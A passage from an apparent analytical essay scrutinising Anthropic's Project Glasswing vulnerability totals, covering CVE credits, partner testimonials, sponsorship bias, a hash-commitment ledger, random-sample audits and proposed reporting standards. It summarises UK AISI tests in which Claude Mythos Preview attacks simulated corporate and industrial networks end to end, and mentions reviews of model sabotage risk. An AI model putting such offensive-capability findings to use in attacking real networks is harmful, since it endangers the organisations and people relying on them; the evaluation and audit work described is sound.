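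There are good reasons to expect fewer public records than reported bugs. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were in systems it runs itself. When a company repairs its own online service, customers have nothing to install, so it usually doesn't publish a record. Companies can also fix flaws in new code before releasing it, and many of the bugs found in the spring may still have been secret in November. One record can cover several flaws, and two partners may have counted the same flaw in a shared library.

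Grouping alone can greatly change the number of CVE records. Palo Alto Networks (2026) put 75 issues into 26 records in May, or about three per record. At that ratio, 129,000 flaws would need almost 45,000 records, nearly half of all those published in the year. Mozilla put 271 Firefox 150 bugs into three records, and at that ratio the same 129,000 flaws would need only about 1,400.

VulnCheck's figures imply that the catalogue gained about 35,000 records in the first half of the year, which leaves about 58,000 for July to 9 November. The monthly average more than doubled, from just under 6,000 to about 13,500. Many flaws that Glasswing's partners found in the spring would have become public in those months, so they may account for some of the increase. Other companies' AI tools may account for as much or more. VulnCheck could trace only 442 records to Anthropic, but a partner that finds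 a flaw in its own product need not mention Claude in the record.

### What the testimonials leave out

Anthropic's choice of partners affects how many flaws are found. In June it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners such an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Those criteria are sensible for a defence programme, but they favour organisations with large, old codebases and their own security teams. Such organisations will find far more flaws than a typical business would with the same model.

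The May update reports that "several" partners had increased their rate of finding bugs more than tenfold. There are about 50 partners, so "several" could mean five, and the update doesn't give results for the rest. It also doesn't compare the money and staff time that the partners that improved spent before and after. At the April launch, Amazon Web Services said that the model was already helping to strengthen its code, but it didn't say how many flaws had been found. Anthropic also says that an unnamed bank used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which only the bank and Anthropic can confirm.

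Palo Alto Networks published enough detail to show how the choice of comparison affects a testimonial. In May, the company completed its first full scan of more than 130 products.

| Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|
| 26 CVE records, against fewer than 5 in a usual month | More than 5 times |
| 75 vulnerabilities, against 5 to 10 in a usual month | 7.5 to 15 times |
| 75 issues, against fewer than 5 CVE records | More than 15 times |

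The company's bulletin gives the CVE figures. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the second comparison, at the cautious end of the range. The last comparison would be wrong because it mixes two units, but a careless reader of the bulletin could easily make it.

All of these comparisons set a first scan against an ordinary month. A first scan with a new tool finds flaws that have built up over years, so the next one will probably find fewer. Anthropic's update reports that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, but it doesn't mention that Palo Alto Networks had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

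A smaller dispute concerned what belonged in the count. Palo Alto Networks had excluded flaws in products from CyberArk, a company it acquired, but the security blog flyingpenguin pointed out that three of the May CVE records concern a product that came with that acquisition. Removing them would leave 23, still well above the usual monthly number. More seriously, the blog argues that the flaws include routine types that conventional code scanners have caught for more than twenty years.

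Several early users reported weaknesses that Anthropic's update omits. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that about 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks were false positives, though the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Anthropic instead cites, without a figure, the Cloudflare team's view that the false-positive rate was better than that of human testers. It also quotes XBOW's praise for the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" on a token-for-token basis, but leaves out XBOW's statements that the model was less powerful at validating exploits and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

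In the update, Anthropic recommends a guide from Cisco but omits the guide's warning that unreviewed output from frontier models is wrong often enough to be "worthless". That warning was about frontier models in general, and Cisco's security chief told Insurance Journal that Mythos helps experienced staff reduce false positives. Both can be true, since a model may produce many false alarms on its own but few when a good team uses it. But a reader who saw only what Anthropic selected would learn much less about the work needed to get good results.

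Until Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules in May, outsiders heard mostly what the company chose to pass on, which made its selection more important. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, wrote that the discussion moved "from hype to measured evaluation" in the week of the change, when Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both published results.

Even partners with permission to speak may be tactful, because they may want access to the next model. One person with early access, whom Insurance Journal doesn't name, said that AI had been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years". The same person agreed that Mythos was an improvement and could find more with a less detailed prompt. One anonymous interview is weak evidence, but this one is noticeably less enthusiastic than the statements partners have signed.

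### Evidence from medicine, leaderboards and audits

Medicine has the best evidence on how much sponsorship changes published results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded drug and device studies with others. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that treatments worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

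The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference, because companies may choose to fund more promising treatments. Even so, a sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything, for instance by testing its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's.

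Comparisons between rival products show a stronger pattern. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another, and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. The claims that Anthropic, AISLE and Semgrep make about one another's systems invite the same suspicion.

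Selective reporting also affects AI rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even if every vote is genuine. Quoting only the few most impressed partners out of 50 has the same effect. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, and several of its authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

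*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that is more relevant to the firms that review Anthropic's candidates. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under this system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

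Like the factories under the old system, Anthropic picks the firms whose verdicts produce its true-positive rate. But it has a weaker incentive to pick lenient ones. It wants maintainers to keep reading its reports, so it has a reason to value a firm that rejects bad reports. Maintainers also recheck the findings they receive, whereas few people recheck a factory's emissions.

None of these studies shows how much to discount the Glasswing totals. A survey of partners has neither the control group of a drug trial nor the plan that researchers usually register before one, so it leaves more room to choose what to report. But a bias as large as the one in the Cochrane review couldn't turn an ordinary month at Palo Alto Networks into one with 75 vulnerabilities.

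### The case for believing the partners

Only the partners can count most of these flaws. Microsoft won't give outsiders its private code just to check a survey answer, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Readers who rejected every partner report would have to ignore most of the evidence about how the model performs on commercial software.

Partners also have good reasons not to exaggerate. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so announcing 75 flaws in them reflected badly on the company. A company that admits to thousands of vulnerabilities can expect questions from customers, regulators and shareholders. Google and Microsoft have another reason, because Google makes competing models and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

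False alarms cost money too. If 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks were wrong, its engineers would have had to examine roughly 107 to find 75 real ones. Anthropic's credits covered computing but not those engineers' time. A company that has to fix the findings it accepts will soon become strict about accepting them.

This is a strong defence of reports like the one from Palo Alto Networks, which patched the flaws and published CVE records that outsiders can read, but a weaker one of the 129,000 figure. Partners don't have to repair anything because of a number they give in a survey, so a partner could be strict about its repair list and still give Anthropic a generous total. Partners also have less reason to fear embarrassment, because Anthropic published only the sum of their totals.

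In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a cryptographer and longtime writer on security, objects to relying on Anthropic's word. He called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and found something fishy in the May data that he couldn't explain. He considers it a big problem that Anthropic refuses to release details and "just says 'trust us'".

Schneier also states flatly that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that he couldn't know this without the secret data he was complaining about, which seems fair. Schneier's objection to the secrecy is more convincing and doesn't depend on that claim.

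Anthropic has good reason to keep the location and nature of unpatched flaws secret. That reason doesn't extend to the number of partners who answered the survey, the wording of the questions or the definition of "verified", none of which would help an attacker. In May, Anthropic promised much more detail once patches were widely deployed. In October it announced a far larger total. The same week, it conceded that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, as it launched its Cyber Mission for defenders (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the partners in the survey had still not disclosed how many of their flaws they had fixed.

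## How outsiders can check a count

Outsiders can't check most of the 129,000 flaws the partners reported, but Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software has produced more evidence they can check: credits in public records, repairs that anyone can read, and a ledger of findings.

### Public credits

VulnCheck credited 40 CVE records to Anthropic in April, based on Patrick Garrity's search of the whole catalogue for the word "Anthropic". VulnCheck's account of the search lists 75 matching records, of which Garrity excluded 35 because they described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in software that connects to them.

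CNAs have no standard wording for credits. Some of the 40 records name seven researchers "using Claude from Anthropic", others name a single researcher, and several credit Calif.io, a security firm that works with Anthropic. The search would have missed a record that gave only a researcher's name. Garrity has since added GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger to his sources, and he also reads advisories by hand to find what a search would miss. By 9 November he had 442 CVE records that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. He publishes the list, so readers can correct it. For instance, the April summary attributes ten of the 40 records to work with Calif.io, but the list shows nine.

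The method misses any flaw that a maintainer fixed without a CVE record. In February, Joe (2026), a contributor to a public security mailing list, looked up flaws that Anthropic had described in the smart-card software OpenSC, the image library cgif and the document program Ghostscript, and found fixes in the public code but no CVE records. GitHub (2023) reported that its security researchers had credit for 500 CVE records but had helped to fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Some of the rest were in unreleased code, so no user needed a warning.

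A count based on credits misses flaws that a company files under its own name, such as the 271 in Mozilla's rollups. Epoch AI's count of serious records from 21 organisations doesn't use credits, so it includes flaws like these but can't show which tool found them.

The 442 records also include work from outside Glasswing. Of the first 40, 28 were for Firefox flaws published in February and March, before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Anthropic presumably found most of those flaws in its search with Claude Opus 4.6. Another record, for OpenSSL, credits two AISLE researchers alongside one from Anthropic.

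On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 230 CVE records for everything in its ledger. Nearly half of Garrity's 442 records must therefore be for flaws outside the ledger, unless Anthropic has overlooked some, as it has before. In June, Garrity found that the ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had one.

### Who found CVE-2026-6772?

Even a record on Anthropic's own list can be hard to attribute. CVE-2026-6772 is a buffer overflow in NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. Anthropic's public page for the finding, *ANT-2026-1ZNMP148 · nss* (2026), credits Claude Mythos Preview, but Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026) names the reporter as "sseehra".

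The order of events suggests that sseehra was first. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6772* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, links the flaw to bug 2026089 in Mozilla's tracker. Mozilla numbers its bugs in sequence. An unrelated report, *IdenTrust*, by the user roots, is bug 2025917 and dates from about 25 March. Bug 2026089 is 172 numbers later, so it probably dates from within a day or so of that report.

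| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 25 March | Someone opens bug 2026089 (estimated from its number) |
| 29 March | Anthropic logs Claude's finding |
| 9 April | Trail of Bits, a review firm, sends the finding to Mozilla |
| 13 April | Mozilla releases a version of NSS with the fix |
| 21 April | Mozilla publishes its advisory, crediting sseehra |
| 22 May | Anthropic opens its public ledger |

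The fix was easy to overlook because Mozilla's *NSS 3.122.1 release notes* (2026) describe it as clarifying how the two sides negotiate these features and don't mention security.

If the estimate is right, Mozilla had known about the flaw for two weeks when Anthropic's report arrived. Under the dashboard's definitions, the finding still counts as a true positive, as reported and as patched. But the dates don't prove that Claude found the flaw second. Claude may have found it some time before Anthropic logged it, and sseehra may have been using Claude or working with Anthropic.

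The severity ratings don't match either. Anthropic's page gives the maintainer's rating as high, but Mozilla's advisory rates the flaw moderate. INCIBE lists a CVSS score of 7.5, which is high, so Anthropic may have taken its "maintainer" rating from a score like that one. Finding these discrepancies for one flaw took five public documents, and most findings in the ledger don't yet have a public page to start from.

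### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic's ledger is meant to let outsiders check findings that are still secret. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its code or to find two texts with the same code. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, whose codes are 128 characters long.

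According to Anthropic's guide to the dashboard, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a file, including the project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. If a program demonstrates the flaw, the file contains a hash of that program.
2. It computes the hash of the file and publishes the hash with a date, but keeps the file secret.
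3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

The file has a strict layout, with no spare spaces, because one extra space would change the hash. If the hashes match, the text existed by the time the first hash became public, and Anthropic hasn't altered it since. Without this check, a company could wait for someone else to publish a flaw and then claim to have known about it for months.

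A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, since anyone can hash a false report. It also doesn't show that the flaw is new or serious. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XKHM3P45 · nss* (2026) describes another NSS flaw, which Mozilla patched on 16 April. Anthropic's hash dates from 8 May, the day it sent the report, about three weeks after the patch. Claude had rated the flaw critical, but the review firm rated it low.

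The text behind a hash can also be vague, which makes the hash weaker evidence because more than one bug might fit the description. The file for that flaw leaves the location blank and lists the faulty function as missing from the available data. The file for CVE-2026-6772 has no steps to reproduce the flaw and no demonstration program, and according to its page, nobody had yet triggered the flaw by running the code.

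### Dates and gaps in the ledger

A hash proves a date only if someone other than Anthropic saw it on that date. The page for CVE-2026-6772 dates its hash to 9 April, but the ledger didn't open until 22 May. Unless the hash appeared elsewhere first, an outsider can be sure only that the text existed by 22 May. Mozilla had published its advisory a month earlier, so anyone could have written the description by then.

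In a copy of the dashboard from May, Anthropic says the ledger allows a finding's "existence and commitment date" to be proved. In the November version, it says only that readers can check later details against the hashes. It warns that the commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash.

Updating the ledger in large batches makes the dates even harder to check. Both NSS pages give 17 August as the date Anthropic revealed the details. But Garrity reported on 8 September that the ledger had not been updated from its launch until the previous week. Anthropic could largely solve this by publishing each hash on the day it is computed, in a place where others automatically keep copies.

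Anyone can already confirm the totals that Anthropic's dashboard reported in May, because Alan Coopersmith posted them to a publicly archived security mailing list the day after the ledger opened. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each update, which outsiders can use to detect later changes to the figures but not mistakes in the original data.

The ledger has never been complete. In June, Garrity noticed that it lacked the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, one of the main examples in Anthropic's April announcement. The flaw was on the list by November. In September, he found 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger but only 70 in the separate CVE list. An entry's identifier can also change. The page Garrity cited in June for the Ghost flaw has a different identifier from the one in Anthropic's November list for the same CVE number. Anthropic may have merged two entries, or edited the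 details and created a new entry.

The ledger's 7,349 entries leave out most of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic could discard a false candidate without publishing a hash for it, so outsiders can't use the ledger to confirm the true-positive rate.

Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings, so it can't quietly delete its mistakes. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date. If it withdraws one afterwards, the page normally stays up with the date and any recorded reason. Anthropic can also "clear" a published finding, which keeps the hash and identifiers but removes the report and the file that readers would need to check them.

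### Auditing a random sample

An independent evaluator could check a random sample of the 37,966 candidates to estimate how many are real. Neither credits nor hashes can show that number.

Anthropic would first give the evaluator the full list of candidates and publish a hash of it, so that nobody could remove weak ones later. The evaluator would draw the sample with random numbers that neither side controls. Reviewers would then try to reproduce each candidate without seeing Claude's severity rating or any earlier verdict. The evaluator could also add findings known to be false, such as reports about repaired code, to measure how often the reviewers accept them.

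Suppose the evaluator draws 300 candidates and the reviewers judge 240 valid, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300), about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The list would then contain 30,400 valid findings, give or take 1,700.

Reviewing 300 candidates would greatly narrow the range of 6,009 to 37,599 that the existing reviews leave open. The outside firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between May and November, so this would take them less than two weeks. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many reviews.

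The evaluator would probably want to sample each severity band separately. As of May, Claude had rated 27% of the candidates high or critical, so a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 81 of them. Drawing 150 from each band gives a better estimate for the serious candidates, but the evaluator must then weight the results by band size when combining them. The table combines real totals from May with invented results.

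| Claude's rating | Candidates | Drawn | Valid | Estimated valid in the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 150 | 135 (90%) | 5,582 |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | 150 | 105 (70%) | 11,772 |
| All | 23,019 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 17,354 (75%) |

The reviewers again accept 240 of 300, or 80%, but the correct estimate for the whole list is 75% because the less reliable band is much larger. Anthropic's true-positive rate is also unweighted.

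Setting up a program for testing takes time, so an evaluator might prefer to pick 30 projects at random and check ten findings in each. But findings in the same project tend to resemble one another. Claude may misread the same piece of code ten times, or a maintainer may have a strict policy that rules out all ten.

Statisticians measure this resemblance on a scale from 0 (findings from the same project are no more alike than findings from different projects) to 1 (findings from the same project all get the same verdict). If it is 0.3, the 300 findings are only as informative as about 81 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the margin of error almost doubles, to 8.7 points. Checking three findings in each of 100 projects would take more work but would reduce the margin to 5.7 points.

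A random sample also misses most duplicates. Even if every bug appeared on the list exactly twice, a sample of 300 would contain only about one matching pair. The evaluator would have to search the whole list for copies of each sampled finding, then count a finding with one copy as half a bug. For example, if 120 of the 240 valid findings were unique and the other 120 each had one copy elsewhere, they would amount to 180 bugs. Scaled up to the whole list, that is about 22,800 separate bugs instead of 30,400 valid findings.

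The evaluator would also need to decide in advance what "valid" means. Of curl's 45 reports, 91% would have counted as valid if the word meant a real bug, and 11% if it meant a vulnerability. Recording both verdicts would add little work, because reviewers have to understand the bug in either case.

An audit like this wouldn't cover the partners' 129,000 flaws or show how many flaws Claude missed.

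### Released bug reports

Another option is to publish some of the findings in full. Mozilla normally keeps security bug reports private for a while after a fix, but it released early some of the reports on bugs that Mythos Preview had found. An outsider can read such a report, run the test case on an unpatched version of Firefox and judge how difficult the bug was to find. The report is much better evidence about an individual bug than a total count is.

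Opened reports are weaker evidence when the company chooses which ones to open, as Mozilla did. It had good reasons to choose interesting ones and to leave out those that would help attackers most. Suppose a company has 271 findings and publishes 12, all of them real. If it picked the 12 itself, the other 259 could all be false. If someone drew them at random instead, readers could be 95% confident that at least 78% of the 271 findings were real, because a lower share would produce 12 real ones in a row less than 5% of the time.

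Anthropic's published findings are also a selected group, even if nobody picks them for their quality. The 202 fixed findings in the September ledger came from 113 projects, so they cover a wide range of software. But a finding is marked "fixed" only if someone repaired the code, so the bug was very likely real. An outsider who reproduced all 202 would therefore learn a lot about what Claude can find but almost nothing about how often it is wrong.

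### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

An evaluator with access to the model can test it directly instead of relying on the developer's counts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

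The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office network before reaching the equipment.

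AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results alongside those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two equally good models would often differ by three successes. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the newer version also completed a simulation that no model had finished before.

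Comparisons between these tests and the counts depend on which version of Mythos Preview was used. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing's partners had the stronger version, so AISI's first results probably understate the capabilities of the model the partners were using. But Anthropic's dashboard mentions an early snapshot of Mythos Preview among the models that scanned open-source code.

AISI discloses the limits of its tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools. Mythos Preview started with network access, and AISI didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who could afford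 more tokens might do better.

The shorter tasks have become too easy. AISI uses them to estimate the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI can't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

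AISI's results are much better evidence of ability than any of Anthropic's totals, because AISI set the tasks, recorded the failures and gave other models the same tests. The results also don't depend on a counting rule, a partner's survey or a maintainer's response time. But they measure how well a model attacks a network that AISI built with weaknesses in it. A model could be excellent at that and mediocre at finding unknown flaws in a mature program like curl, so the tests can't confirm that Anthropic's candidates or the partners' 129,000 flaws are real.

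Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the institute's research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. This is closer to what Glasswing's partners do, and AISI has no model to sell. But AISI owned the system and judged the findings itself, so a total from this exercise would be as hard for outsiders to check as one from Cloudflare.

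## What independent evaluators could require

Evaluators who want a developer to explain a count can already cite several published standards. Most cover benchmark tests or the evaluators' own independence, so only parts of them apply to a count of flaws found in real software.

### Existing standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for model reports, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report that follows STREAM gives the exact version of the model, the number of test questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. If people graded the answers, the report also states how often the graders agreed. It should explain what result would have proved its conclusion wrong and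 describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Stating the exact version would have prevented some confusion over Claude Mythos Preview, because some outside testers had a weaker version than the partners did.

STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, which is probably true for a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks. A search of real software has no such list, so it also needs a counting rule, a definition of each stage and a check for duplicates, none of which STREAM includes. STREAM also addresses only how a test is reported, so a company could follow it fully and still report a bad test.

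The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers the terms on which evaluators work, such as their conflicts of interest. Those terms could apply to an audit of a vulnerability count as easily as to a benchmark test, but they don't specify what the auditor should count. In September 2026 the forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and no other significant business with those companies. Glasswing's partners couldn't serve as evaluators on those terms because they are Anthropic's customers or potential customers.

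Other researchers have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI developers. The lowest is an audit of one system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They could therefore check a count from real-world use if the developer based such a claim on it, as Anthropic did when it cited thousands of vulnerabilities as a reason to restrict Mythos Preview.

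Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The duty applies to evaluations of the model, so it probably doesn't cover a total that partners compiled from their own work. Such a total fits better under post-market monitoring, in which a company tracks what happens after release and uses the results in its risk analysis.

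### Tests from financial audit

Accountants have long had to decide whether to believe a company's total. They run separate tests because a total can be wrong in several ways.

An auditor checks that a company's inventory exists by picking items from its list and looking for each one in the warehouse. An evaluator could check a vulnerability count the same way, by picking findings and asking for the faulty code, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the reviewer's verdict. Outsiders could do this for 217 of the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in November, because those had public entries.

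To check that an inventory list is complete, an auditor starts with the goods in the warehouse and looks for them on the list. Completeness matters most for debts, which a company might prefer to leave out. It might also prefer to leave out a model's failures, including rejected candidates, searches that found nothing, and partners who tried the model and gave up. An auditor who started from a list of successes would never find these. It would be better to start from Anthropic's billing records, which should show every partner that ran the model and how much it used. The auditor could then ask what each partner got for its money.

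An audit's valuation test checks whether a company has priced each item correctly. For software flaws, the equivalent is checking severity. An auditor would have a second person rate a sample of the flaws without seeing the first rating. This would immediately reveal discrepancies like the one in Temporal Server, where Claude rated a flaw critical and the maintainers scored it 2.3.

The cut-off test checks that each item belongs to the period in which the company recorded it. Suppose a partner uses Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw on 30 March, confirms it on 20 April after switching to Mythos Preview, and patches it in June. If the partner counts flaws by confirmation date, this one will go into Glasswing's first-month total and be credited to Mythos Preview, even though the partner found it with Opus 4.6.

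Auditors also check that a company owns what it lists. The equivalent for a flaw is checking who found it, which was hard to do for CVE-2026-6772, the NSS flaw that both Anthropic and another reporter have been credited with finding.

The amount of checking can vary too. In a full audit, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of serious errors. In a cheaper option, the client and the auditor agree on a short list of checks. The auditor carries them out and reports what each one showed, but gives no opinion on the accounts as a whole.

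A full audit of the 129,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported in October would require testing findings inside dozens of companies. Agreed checks on the same figure might take a few days at Anthropic's offices. An auditor could add up the survey answers, count the partners that replied, read the questionnaire and compare some of the recorded answers with what the partners sent. The auditor might then report, for example, that the sum was correct, that 63 of 200 partners had replied and that the questionnaire didn't define "verified". These checks wouldn't show that any flaw was real, but readers would know far more about the total than they do now.

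When checks require a company's agreement, the company can accept only those it expects to pass, then advertise that an outsider has checked its figures. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing every check they proposed, including the ones the company refused.

### A proposed minimum

The table is a synthesis of STREAM, the audit tests and the problems with the Glasswing figures. No standards body has adopted it.

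| Item | What the publisher of a count should state |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | When two observations are one item, with a difficult example |
| Stage | Whether the items are candidates, confirmed, reported or patched, and on what date |
| Full denominator | All candidates, including rejected and unreviewed ones, and searches that found nothing |
| Severity rater | Who rated the flaws, on what scale, and how often a second rater agreed |
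| Effort | Model runs, spending, staff time and the harness |
| Earlier model | What an earlier model found in the same code on the same budget |
| Duplicates | How many the publisher removed, and whether it compared different partners' lists |
| Attribution | What other tools and people contributed, and whether anyone had reported the flaw first |
| Interests | Any access, credits, payments or investments that link the counters to the developer |
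| Survey response | How many organisations the developer asked, how many answered, and the questions |
| Random sample | Whether an outsider could draw one, and the result |

A developer could supply the stage, the interests and the survey response in an afternoon, because it should already have that information. It may not know which counting rule each partner used. If it doesn't, it should disclose that, so readers know the total mixes different units.

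The random sample matters most because it gives an outsider a chance to discover that the developer is wrong. Readers have to take the developer's word for nearly everything else in the table. The full denominator is second in importance, because without it a large count might only reflect a large search.

Some published counts already meet parts of this minimum. OpenAI disclosed that it attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 mathematical results, and Mozilla gave the severity of its 271 Firefox bugs and a breakdown of the other bugs it fixed that month. Neither company published the full cost.

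### Anthropic's May claim, rewritten

In May, Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Under the proposed minimum, the claim would read roughly as follows, with blanks for information that isn't public.

> As of ____ 2026, ____ of Anthropic's roughly 50 Glasswing partners had reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview since ____ 2026. ____ rated their severity on the ____ scale. Partners counted two observations as one vulnerability if ____. By that date, people had confirmed ____ of the vulnerabilities and partners had patched ____. The searches had produced ____ candidates, of which reviewers had rejected ____ and not yet examined ____. Partners had used $____ of tokens and ____ hours of staff time. An earlier model, ____, found ____ vulnerabilities with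 the same budget and code. Anthropic removed ____ duplicates from the partners' combined lists. Other people or tools had already found ____ of the rest. Anthropic gave the partners access and usage credits, and some partners invest in Anthropic or sell its models. An outside reviewer picked ____ vulnerabilities at random and confirmed ____ of them.

The paragraph has 19 blanks. Even the starting date is uncertain, because Amazon Web Services was already using the model on its own code when Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April.

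Individual partners' reports supply a little of the missing information. Cloudflare rated 400 of its bugs high or critical, which would be at most 4% of the partners' total and about twice the average of 200 per partner. Palo Alto Networks used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so the blank for bugs found with other tools shouldn't be zero unless the company left those bugs out of its count.

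Anthropic may not know some of the answers. Partners may not have recorded their staff time, and probably nobody has compared all their lists for duplicates. "Unknown" would be an acceptable entry in those cases. The blanks about an earlier model and a random sample may have no answer, because no one has reported running such tests.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators have recently gained much better access to AI companies, which could help fill gaps like these. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, was getting "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require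 some redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

METR published its first major assessment under this arrangement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

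The assessment is a good example of how to report an uncertain number. METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic could similarly publish vulnerability totals under two or three counting rules.

Readers can't check the conclusion, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement of that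 evidence.

Some redactions are less damaging. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions.

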